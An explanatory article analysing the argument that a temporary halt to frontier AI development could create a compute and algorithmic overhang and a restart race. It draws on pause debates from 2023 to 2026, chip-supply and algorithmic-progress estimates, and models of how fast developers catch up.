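# Compute overhang and restart races after a temporary halt to AI development

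## The argument against a halt that expires, and what overhang means

A halt to AI development, often called a pause or a moratorium, is a binding stop on building AI systems above some level of capability. Governments could impose one by law or treaty, or companies could agree on one among themselves. Supporters want time to learn how to make advanced systems safe and to set up institutions that can supervise them. A common objection is that developers may leave the halt able to advance much faster than when they entered it, because factories will have kept delivering chips and researchers will have kept finding better methods. Writers on AI call this stored capacity a compute overhang or hardware overhang. The objection is strongest against a halt that expires on a date fixed in advance, because rivals can prepare for that date.

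### What a training run needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developers train it by running enormous quantities of text, code and other material through a network of numbers and adjusting the numbers to improve the network's output. This requires compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. It also requires methods, data, and staff who can manage a run of that size. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, a single measure of how much a developer can do.

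These inputs depend on one another. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models capability as depending on compute and algorithms, and researchers discover algorithms by running experiments that also use compute. A rule that takes chips away from experiments therefore slows algorithmic progress too. How well developers use compute also depends on experience. Zach Stein-Perlman observed in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (September 2023) that a very large training run would go better for a developer who had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A halt would prevent developers from practicing on progressively larger runs, even if they could still stockpile chips.

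Running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions, is called inference, and it takes far less compute per copy than training. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post guessed that OpenAI used about 10,000 chips to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, and that a copy ran on about eight. If that guess is roughly right, the chips that trained the model could afterwards run more than a thousand copies of it. Developers divide their chips between training and inference. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates three uses: serving customers, capability research (training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods) and safety research. All three use the same chips, so halting one frees chips for the others.

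### The debate from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023, brought the idea of a halt to a wide public. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the stop to be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer, with a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly, but they did not want "a pause on AI development in general". Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the halt was meant only for the largest training runs, with a run's total computation used as a proxy for the model's power. The institute also conceded that the new forms of oversight it hoped for would take longer than six months to arrange, so a halt of the minimum length would have ended before its main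 task was finished.

By 2026 employees and heads of the leading companies were asking for restraint, though not for a halt. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies must slow the rate of improvement, but that "pacing does not mean halting model training". Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.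 In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. The dispute has therefore moved from whether to restrain development to how far to restrain it, which includes the question of what happens when the restraint ends.

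### What a halt may stop

The narrowest kind of halt covers only the largest training runs, as in the 2023 letter. Researchers can keep experimenting below the threshold, and chip makers can keep delivering chips. Anthropic has begun a small voluntary version. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company is delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first and broadest phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put such a delay into the forecasting model of his group, the AI Futures Project. With other research continuing, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. This is a model's estimate for one short delay, and nobody has measured the real effect. Still,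 it shows why the scope of a halt matters as much as its length, because developers may recover most of the lost time if research continues.

A wider halt covers all capability research, including experiments. Lifland favours this approach. He would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown along the lines of published proposals such as Plan A or Plan S. Such a halt would be difficult to enforce. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, pointed out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that outsiders can restrict access to compute much more easily than they can monitor and prevent research on algorithms. As methods improve, any compute that escapes the restrictions can be used to achieve more. A ban on all capability research may therefore stop large training runs in practice but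 leave much of the work on algorithms unaffected.

The broadest halt would also stop chip production, so the stock of hardware would no longer grow. Governments would then have to restrain an industry that also serves users with no interest in frontier AI.

Halts of equal scope can differ in what developers may do with the chips they already own. Gan compares a pause in which every chip serves customers with one in which the chips freed from capability research go to safety research. The two look alike from outside because no stronger model appears in either, but only the second produces knowledge that can protect people later.

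### The argument in five premises

Critics of temporary halts rarely set out their case in full. It has five premises:

1. **Inputs accumulate.** During the halt chips, data centres and methods build up that developers may not use to train stronger models.
2. **Developers convert the inputs into capability quickly.** Once the rules allow it, they advance faster than they did before the halt and move back towards the level they would have reached without it.
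3. **Faster progress is more dangerous.** The same gain in capability carries more risk when it comes in a few months than when it comes over several years.
4. **A known end date invites preparation.** Rivals plan for the day of expiry and compete from the first hour to advance first.
5. **The safety gained during the halt does not make up for this.** What researchers and governments learn in the meantime is worth less than the danger that the halt adds.

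Stein-Perlman stated the first two premises more precisely. He wrote that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later if and only if the limit ends suddenly (or developers evade it) and progress can largely catch up. Either condition can fail, because a government can raise the limit gradually and progress may not catch up. In one view, developers quickly reach the level they would have reached without the limit. In the opposite view, a developer who stops for a year resumes at the old rate and remains a year behind. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere between the two but did not know where.

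Fast progress is more dangerous at some levels of capability than at others. Stein-Perlman argued that time is most valuable to safety researchers shortly before dangerous models arrive, when they can study powerful models and see more clearly what dangerous ones will look like. A burst of progress among weak models might therefore do little harm, while one just below the dangerous level would use up the most useful months. The starting point of a halt matters because any catch-up growth (progress faster than the old rate) will occur at the capability levels just above it.

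Preparing for the end date creates a strategic problem as well as a technical one. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin, a fellow there, described the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not exploit it. A halt with an expiry date creates the same dilemma over preparing for the restart. A company that expects its rivals to book data centres and rehearse training plans for the first permitted day will fall behind if it does nothing, even if all of them would prefer a calm restart. This competition is a restart race, and it can begin while every party is still obeying the halt.

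The fifth premise depends on how well people use the time. Amodei wrote in September that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with it. He compared studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models teach far more, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Gan argues that extra time has value only if safety research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured how productive that research is. He also distinguishes state hazard, which accrues for each month that a model of a given capability exists, from step hazard, which accrues for each advance to a stronger model. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. If developers learn nothing during the pause, they still have every later step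 ahead of them and have added months of exposure to the models they already run, so in his account a halt can do harm even without overhang.

The premises support two conclusions of different strength, and much of the debate runs them together. Write P₀ for the probability of catastrophe with no halt and P₁ for the probability with a halt that expires. The weak conclusion is that P₁ is about equal to P₀: the old risk returns. The strong conclusion is that P₁ is greater than P₀: the risk returns worse than before. The difference between them comes from a simple balance:

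P₁ − P₀ = danger added by the halt − danger removed by what people learn and build during it

The added danger includes faster progress, racing and longer exposure to existing models. For the strong conclusion, it must exceed the danger removed.

The weak conclusion does not require any overhang. Even if no inputs accumulate and progress resumes at its old pace, the same dangerous models arrive later, and the world is no better prepared for them unless somebody has learned how to handle them. Showing that overhang is small would therefore not justify a halt in which nobody does that work. A large overhang would not establish the strong conclusion either, since a productive year of safety research might outweigh a fast restart. Amodei's complaint about 2023 supports only the weak conclusion, because he objected that the time would have been wasted, not that a halt would have done damage. The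 philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) leaves room for the strong conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Carlsmith also lists overhangs among the ways restraint can backfire, though he finds the case for being able to restrain development quite strong.

Many supporters of a halt reject the assumption that it should end on a set date. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. The Future of Life Institute has moved toward the same view, and its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. If a halt ends only when such a condition is met, the fifth premise should be false on the day it ends. The argument would still apply if the condition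 were too weak or the halt collapsed before the condition was met. Early collapse is a real possibility. Stein-Perlman's list of ways a halt could end includes a government changing its mind, becoming alarmed by a foreign rival's progress, or losing in court.

### How the meaning of overhang changed

The term "overhang" is older than the debate about halts and at first had nothing to do with policy. Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a conference talk he had given with Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI. They considered what might hold back the first human-level AI. If hardware is the obstacle, the first system will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, so few copies can run and further growth must wait for more hardware. If software is the obstacle, computers will have passed the necessary level years before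 the missing idea arrives, so the makers can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg called this surplus of computing power a "hardware overhang" and concluded that AI's arrival would be gradual if it came early and sudden if it came late. He raised the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, as a precaution, but asked who would want to do it.

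Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wider audience, presenting it as one reason AI might advance quickly from human level to far beyond it. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) defined a "computing overhang" as a large amount of cheap computing power that already exists when the software for general intelligence is ready. The AI could be copied across those machines until the copies outnumbered people. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the forecasting project AI Impacts, uses the same meaning and adds that if the software comes while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AIs will be costly and rare.

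In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on the book's chapter about takeoff speed, one participant asked why cheap, useful hardware would be sitting unused, since developers approaching human-level AI would surely have bought more of it already. This is a good objection to an overhang that arises by itself in a competitive market. It has little force against one caused by a halt, because the law would have kept developers from using the chips.

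Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the idea to argue for early development. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he judged that the safest combination was for artificial general intelligence to arrive soon and for the takeoff from the first such system to much stronger successors to be slow, partly because an early start would mean "less of a compute overhang". He did not discuss a halt that expires, but a halt is a clear case of the delay that worried him.

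Online readers disagreed about what Altman meant. One objected that if general AI comes soon, developers will still have plenty of room to buy more compute, so the overhang will be at its largest. Another took him to mean that after a ten-year delay, chips would have improved so much that a small cluster, or even a laptop, might run such a system. Hadshar and Lintz's *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the reasoning more carefully and concedes that a late start followed by an equally slow takeoff would be safer still. The case for an early start therefore rests entirely on the claim that delay makes a slow takeoff less likely. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* criticized Altman's later conduct, arguing that a person worried about surplus compute should not be trying to expand the supply of chips. That criticism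 casts doubt on his sincerity or consistency but does not weaken the argument itself.

In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman reported that researchers used the phrase in several ways and that a plurality of the friends he asked took it to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this definition useless, since very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. He preferred to ask how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. In *Cruxes for overhang*, he applied this idea to policy, defining overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules let them. He wrote that it can be measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. The subject had shifted since 2010 from how many copies of a finished AI could run, which was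 Sandberg and Bostrom's concern, to how large a model developers could train next.

### A working definition

Hardware overhang, in the sense that matters for a halt, is the compute available to developers beyond the amount that the rules let them use for advancing capability. Following Stein-Perlman's measure, one can write it as

H = log₁₀(available compute ÷ permitted compute)

H is zero when developers may use all the compute they have, and rises by one for each factor of ten by which available compute exceeds the permitted amount. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. If a halt freezes the permitted amount at its starting level, available compute is 16 times that amount after two years, and H is about 1.2. H measures how much more compute developers could use for training, not how much capability they would gain from it.

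Algorithmic overhang is the stock of known methods that developers have not yet applied in frontier training. Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency, so the two kinds of overhang multiply. Ten times the chips and methods three times as efficient give thirty times the effective compute, or roughly one and a half orders of magnitude. This calculation assumes that methods from small experiments work equally well in a huge run. Stein-Perlman doubted that they always do, because some improvements appear, or become worth using, only at large scale, and a halt on large runs would keep researchers from finding them.

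A stock of finished but unreleased models differs from a stock of hardware or methods, which become dangerous only after somebody has spent months training with them. A finished model needs no further training, and the company that holds it may already be using it internally, so its state hazard has begun. Such a stock builds up when the rules forbid release but allow training, since developers can go on learning from each run how to make the next model stronger. Lifting a ban on release could therefore change overnight what the public can use, while the frontier hardly moves. The "product overhang" that Reed mentions in a podcast summary is a separate idea, referring to the many uses that society has yet to find for models already on the market.

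### Two borderline cases

Chips that serve customers during a halt still count as part of the surplus, because developers own or rent them and can move many of them to research when the halt ends. How many to count depends on how much business a developer would give up. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory normally devotes half its compute to capability research, and its total compute quadruples in a year. If it uses all its compute to serve customers during a one-year halt and then returns to its usual division, its research gets four times as much compute as before the halt, an increase of 0.6 orders of magnitude. If it instead stops serving customers when the halt ends, its research gets eight times as much, an increase of 0.9 orders of magnitude. The real value should lie between these two, and lower if some of the chips sit in data centres that suit inference better than large training runs.

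Chips that investors would order only after the halt do not count towards the hardware overhang, because they do not exist when the halt expires. Stein-Perlman similarly set aside sudden increases in funding, because they can speed up progress whether or not anyone has paused. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* also treats investment as an overhang separate from hardware and software efficiency. If a halt frightens investors into cancelling orders, the hardware overhang will be smaller than a simple projection of past growth would suggest. If investors trust the end date and order early, the chips count from the day they arrive.

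Some equipment, such as half-built data centres or chips already in production, falls between these cases because developers could have it soon. Whether it counts as available depends on what "quickly" means, which Stein-Perlman's definition doesn't specify. An estimate of hardware overhang therefore needs to state a period, because developers may be able to use much less compute within a month of the halt's expiry than within a year.

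## What accumulates during a halt, and how much

### Chips installed and on order

The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that most of it is less than two years old. Analysts measure the stock in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that became the standard for training in 2023. In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, put total capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July about 60 of the largest data centres, a few of them unfinished, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of deployed AI compute. That share implies a world total of around 44 million. The January and July figures come from different counts, so comparing them does not give a reliable growth rate.

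Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that installed capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The pace has slowed. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over the most recent year, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

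Chips also improve. Epoch AI estimates that the peak performance bought by the average dollar of chip spending has risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so a short halt might coincide with a large improvement or almost none. The estimate takes performance from specification sheets and counts only the price of the chip, but a data centre also needs buildings, networks and power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* attributes 60% of the lifetime cost of a one-gigawatt site to servers, so performance per dollar spent on the whole site may rise by less than 49% a year.

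Much of what arrives during a halt will be the result of decisions that investors made before it. Epoch AI estimated how long different projects take from planning to use:

| Project | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | 6 months |
| Building a data centre for about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Expanding an existing chip factory | 2 years |
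| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to a data centre's lead time, though there are exceptions, such as xAI's Colossus, which was built in 122 days. Sites that investors had already approved would generally keep opening for the first year or two of a halt, regardless of what those investors thought of the new rules. A chip factory started at the beginning of a three-year halt would still be under construction when the halt ended.

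### A three-year halt, worked through

Suppose a halt on training lasts three years and the rules keep permitted compute at its starting level. The amount of compute available at the end depends on which trend one extends.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a confidence interval of four to six. Three years at that rate would multiply compute by about 125, or 2.1 orders of magnitude. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it grows 64-fold in three years, which matches the fourfold annual growth at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. A developer who can spend a billion dollars on chips for a training run both before and after the halt gains only from better chips. At 49% a year, that gives the developer about 3.3 times as much compute after three years.

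The table adds three cases based on the installed stock. H is the hardware overhang in orders of magnitude.

| What continues during the halt | Growth per year | Available compute after three years | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at the historical trend in training runs | 5× | 126× | 2.1 |
| Doubling every six months | 4× | 64× | 1.8 |
| Growth of the installed stock at its average rate since 2022 | 3.3× | 36× | 1.6 |
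| Growth of the installed stock at the latest annual rate | 2.6× | 18× | 1.2 |
| Chip spending stays at last year's level, and owners keep their old chips | varies | 5× | 0.7 |
| A frozen budget for one purchase, with better chips | 1.49× | 3.3× | 0.5 |

If the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in the past year, about 62% of it was added in that year. In the fifth case, buyers keep spending at that year's level for three more years, on chips that improve by 49% a year, and the stock still reaches about five times its starting size. Spending would have to fall close to zero for the overhang to stop growing.

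The first row probably overstates what could accumulate during a halt. Training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips partly because developers have devoted a larger share of their compute to training, and Epoch AI expected in 2025 that this could continue for only another year or two. The row better indicates how large training runs might have become without a halt than how many chips would be available after one.

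Most of the difference between the rows comes from investment. With a frozen budget, the figure is 3.3, and uncertainty about chip improvement moves it only between 2.5 and 4.6. Continued investment raises it to 18 at the latest rate of growth and to 126 on the historical trend. Better chips alone contribute about half an order of magnitude in three years. Going much beyond that requires someone to keep buying more chips or to devote a larger share of them to training.

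### Whether investors would keep buying

A halt removes one of the main reasons to invest. If developers cannot train stronger models, they need fewer chips for training, chip makers have less reason to expand their factories, and fewer people may enter the field. Defenders of a halt use this point against the overhang argument, because an exponential trend from a period of open competition is weak evidence about a period when the law forbids training stronger models. Investors' behavior gives the point some support. Epoch AI expects them to raise spending in steps, funding one expansion, deploying the resulting product and checking the returns before funding the next. During a halt there would be no stronger model to deploy, so investors would have to decide on the next step without their usual evidence.

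The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) took this argument furthest at the end of November, in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. In this account, the only basic forces driving AI forward are steadily improving chips and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and the mood of the markets. Lost momentum is hard to restore, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which money and interest leave the field, and better chips would be the only force still driving AI forward.

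wolajacy is arguing against a pause, out of fear that people would never build superintelligence at all. Yet if the argument is right, the first premise of the overhang argument largely fails. Developers would come out of the halt with something like the last row of the table, or less. Part of the 49% annual improvement comes from design work that AI sales pay for, and if chips improved at only 6% a year, as they did before mid-2024, a frozen budget would buy just 19% more compute after three years. A critic may reasonably be unsure whether a halt would starve the industry or let it stockpile. But the same halt cannot do both in full, and a case against halts that counts both dangers has to divide the probability between them.

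The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to stop AI development for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. This is a good answer to the fear of permanent loss, but it leaves open what would happen to chip orders over three years, since an industry could shrink for that long and still recover.

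The main reply to the investment objection is that finished models earn money. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A halt on training would free chips to meet that demand. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate such a shift with a hypothetical company that cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its compute and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Most of the rest then goes to safety work and systems that check for misuse. They propose a slowdown rather than a halt, but a halt would shift compute in the same direction.

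Existing data centres would almost certainly stay in use. Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The owner of an existing site can therefore cover operating costs by earning about 2.4% of the construction cost each year, so selling inference even at low prices is better than switching the chips off. Building a new site makes sense only if its customers will also repay the $38 billion.

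Whether they would do so is less certain than the present shortage suggests. The example company would need about 2.7 times as much paid use to fill the chips it moves to serving customers, before it ordered any new ones. Capacity would also keep growing. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw compute, because newer hardware suits that work better. Prices also fall quickly once a capability is no longer new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, and still 4.7-fold a year after two years. Companies that could not release stronger models would be selling these older capabilities, so their revenue would grow only if use rose faster than prices fell. That may well happen, since businesses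 are still finding uses for current models, but Sevilla's finding comes from a market that regularly receives better ones.

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Inference alone seems unlikely to sustain such growth for three years, but it could quite plausibly support spending near the current level. Spending at that level would put the hardware overhang between the fourth and fifth rows of the table, at five to eighteen times the starting level. This range is a judgement, and a sharp fall in the markets could lower it.

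Orders placed before a halt take a year or more to arrive, so a six-month halt would end before any loss of investor confidence had much effect on the stock of compute. In a five-year halt, investors' decisions would determine nearly all of that stock.

### How fast methods improve

Effective compute depends on training methods as well as hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) is the usual starting point for estimating how fast methods improve. It compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which corresponds to a factor of 2.8 a year. If that rate continued through a three-year halt, methods would multiply effective compute by about 23, on top of any gain in hardware.

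Roodman and Bye's headline figure looks much larger. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a PhD-level science test at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. At a 13-fold annual decline, the cost would fall about 2,200-fold in three years.

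That number measures more than algorithmic overhang, because several things lower the price at once. Better chips account for some of the decline. Dividing out the 49% annual gain in chip performance leaves a roughly ninefold decline a year, which still reflects more than better methods. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium when a level of performance is new and lose it as competitors catch up. One of their readers added that investors' money lets AI companies sell below cost, so part of a low price may be a subsidy. *The Price of Progress* (2025) likewise attributes falling prices to economic forces, hardware and algorithms, and finds a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year. The measured decline also depends on the test. The same paper cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

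The figure also measures the cost of running a model at a level that some model has already reached. Assessing a halt requires an estimate of how much less compute developers will need to train a model beyond that level. A more efficient architecture can reduce both, but a small model that matches last year's best one does not show that anyone could now train next year's best one for a thirteenth of the cost. Companies also achieve many of the savings by training new models, which a strict halt would forbid.

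### Gains that appear only at scale

How much algorithmic progress would continue under a cap on large training runs depends on where that progress comes from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, removed its modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same result. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the older type of network that the Transformer replaced, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. This is smaller than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains because the improvements partly overlap.

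Even after Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from the literature for innovations they had not tested, such as better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, the total at small scale was about 76-fold. The older estimate was about 290 times as large. They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to the compute of a notable 2023 model gave a 352-fold advantage.

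They calculated a second gain of this kind, from a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. An early rule favoured larger models too heavily, and a later rule corrected it. The correction makes little difference in small runs but cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. The remaining improvements, whose value does not depend on scale, contribute a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. The two gains that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude.

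This result supports Stein-Perlman's point that a cap on large runs would keep researchers from finding some methods. Some might even perform worse at small scale and help only in runs that the cap forbids. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. But methods whose advantage grows with scale can also make progress faster after the restart. If researchers know such a method when the halt begins, or find one during it, its extra benefit will come at the same time as the larger runs, once the cap is lifted.

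Three years of progress at 2.1-fold a year would multiply effective compute by about nine. If only the part of that progress that does not depend on scale continued at its old pace, the factor would be about 1.3. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because a cap near the size of today's largest runs would still allow experiments far larger than those in the study, whose networks had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A cap set far below the frontier would restrict research much more.

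The 352-fold figure also rests on extending curves far beyond the model sizes that Gundlach and colleagues trained, and they acknowledge that it is sensitive to the fitted slope. They did not run their own tests of changes in data. Their study ends in 2023, so it leaves out the later shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They cite an estimate that this shift was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it requires more compute at inference.

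The most direct challenge since then came in September 2026, when Patel and Han argued in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that recent gains owe more to training data than to network design. Gundlach and colleagues cite them in the revised version of their paper and allow that newer datasets could contribute more than the threefold gain they assume. If Patel and Han are right, a cap on large runs would slow progress less than the experiments with network designs suggest, because staff can collect, filter and generate data without a frontier training run and test much of it on smaller models. A large comparison of datasets that Gundlach and colleagues describe used runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, while the largest known run, by Epoch AI's figures, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

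### A cap on large runs or a stop on all capability research

A company that pauses on its own could stop only its frontier training runs, or it could also stop small capability experiments, as Geoffrey Irving (2026) notes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. This choice affects both the methods and the chips that accumulate during the pause.

Under a cap on large runs, research teams stay in place and keep using chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, capability research takes 64% of the company's compute before any shift. A cap forbids only the part that goes into the largest runs, so most of the company's demand for chips might remain, and investors would have a reason to keep funding the company. If the stock of chips grows 18-fold in three years and methods improve between 1.3-fold and 23-fold, effective compute grows roughly 23-fold to 400-fold, or 1.4 to 2.6 orders of magnitude.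 Consistent with this, Lifland estimates that delaying a single pretraining run sets progress back only days when other research continues.

A stop on all capability research would slow the growth of methods and weaken demand for chips. Unless the company in the example found customers or safety work for nearly two thirds of its compute, it would order fewer chips. With spending at last year's level and no new methods, effective compute would rise about fivefold in three years, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If inference paid for continued growth at the latest rate, the increase would be 18-fold, all of it from hardware. A wider halt therefore probably leaves a smaller overhang, and the reduction is largest if investors also lose interest.

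Methods would continue to improve to some extent during any real halt. Algorithmic research is hard for outsiders to monitor, as Carlsmith noted, and the line between capability research and ordinary product work is unclear. Larsen and Dean would count any compute that improves capability, but they admit that a crisp definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases. One is work that makes serving customers cheaper, because the same savings would let a developer generate more of the practice attempts used in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers. Irving would move researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. This makes a pause easier for a company to accept, but it also keeps skilled staff available to use the accumulated chips if the company resumes capability research.

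## How fast developers catch up once a halt ends

A developer who leaves a three-year halt with five to eighteen times as many chips still has the same models it had when the halt began. The second premise of the overhang argument is that developers can use the larger stock of chips to improve their models faster than they did before the halt. How much faster depends on what other resources they are short of.

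### Resuming at the old rate or jumping ahead

Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, described two possibilities that amount to simple models. C(t) is the capability that the leading developer would have at time t without a halt, and τ is the length of the halt in months. In the first model, progress resumes at the old rate, so capability after the halt is C(t − τ) and every later milestone arrives τ months late. In the second, capability jumps to C(t) as soon as the halt ends.

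The models also have different implications for a company considering pausing alone. If it resumes at its old rate, it permanently loses τ months to its rivals, but if it can jump, it regains its lead the day it resumes.

Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay between the two, partly because developers would have missed the practice of progressively larger runs. After a long halt, a developer with eighteen times the chips could jump from the largest known run, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, to nearly 10²⁸, without an intermediate run to test which methods still work at that size.

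He also asked how much weaker a model of GPT-4's size would have been if trained in 2018. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the five years to 2023 were equivalent to roughly a 170-fold increase in compute, and the 2018 model would have been much weaker than GPT-4. Stein-Perlman doubted that history offers a close parallel, meaning a technology whose main input grew steadily until something outside the field stopped it.

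Progress in AI also feeds further progress, because better models speed up research, bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, and generate useful data. A developer that stops loses some of this help, which led Stein-Perlman to think full catch-up even less realistic. If its old models stay on sale, they still bring in revenue and data on how people use them, but the developer restarts without the help of the stronger models it would otherwise have built.

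### What limits speed on the first day

A developer can get more research compute most quickly by reassigning the chips that serve its customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. A company with that split could roughly double its research compute if it stopped serving customers.

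Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use some of those chips to run the developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may be unable to move this compute to research. Such compute made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. During a halt, developers can prepare to move chips to research by writing suitable contracts and testing the software, but they still lose revenue when they move them.

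A company can also enlarge its biggest training run without new chips by diverting compute from other research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs behind released models took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. They put the share at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI could therefore have spent up to ten times as much on a final run by giving up everything else, but without experiments it would have had to guess which design to train.

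**Training time.** The first new frontier model arrives months after the restart, even if its developer starts training as soon as the halt ends. Pretraining a leading model occupies large data centres for several months, according to Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Developers can use better methods to shorten a run as well as to train a larger model. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer whose training becomes 30 times as efficient could cut the length of a run to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model.

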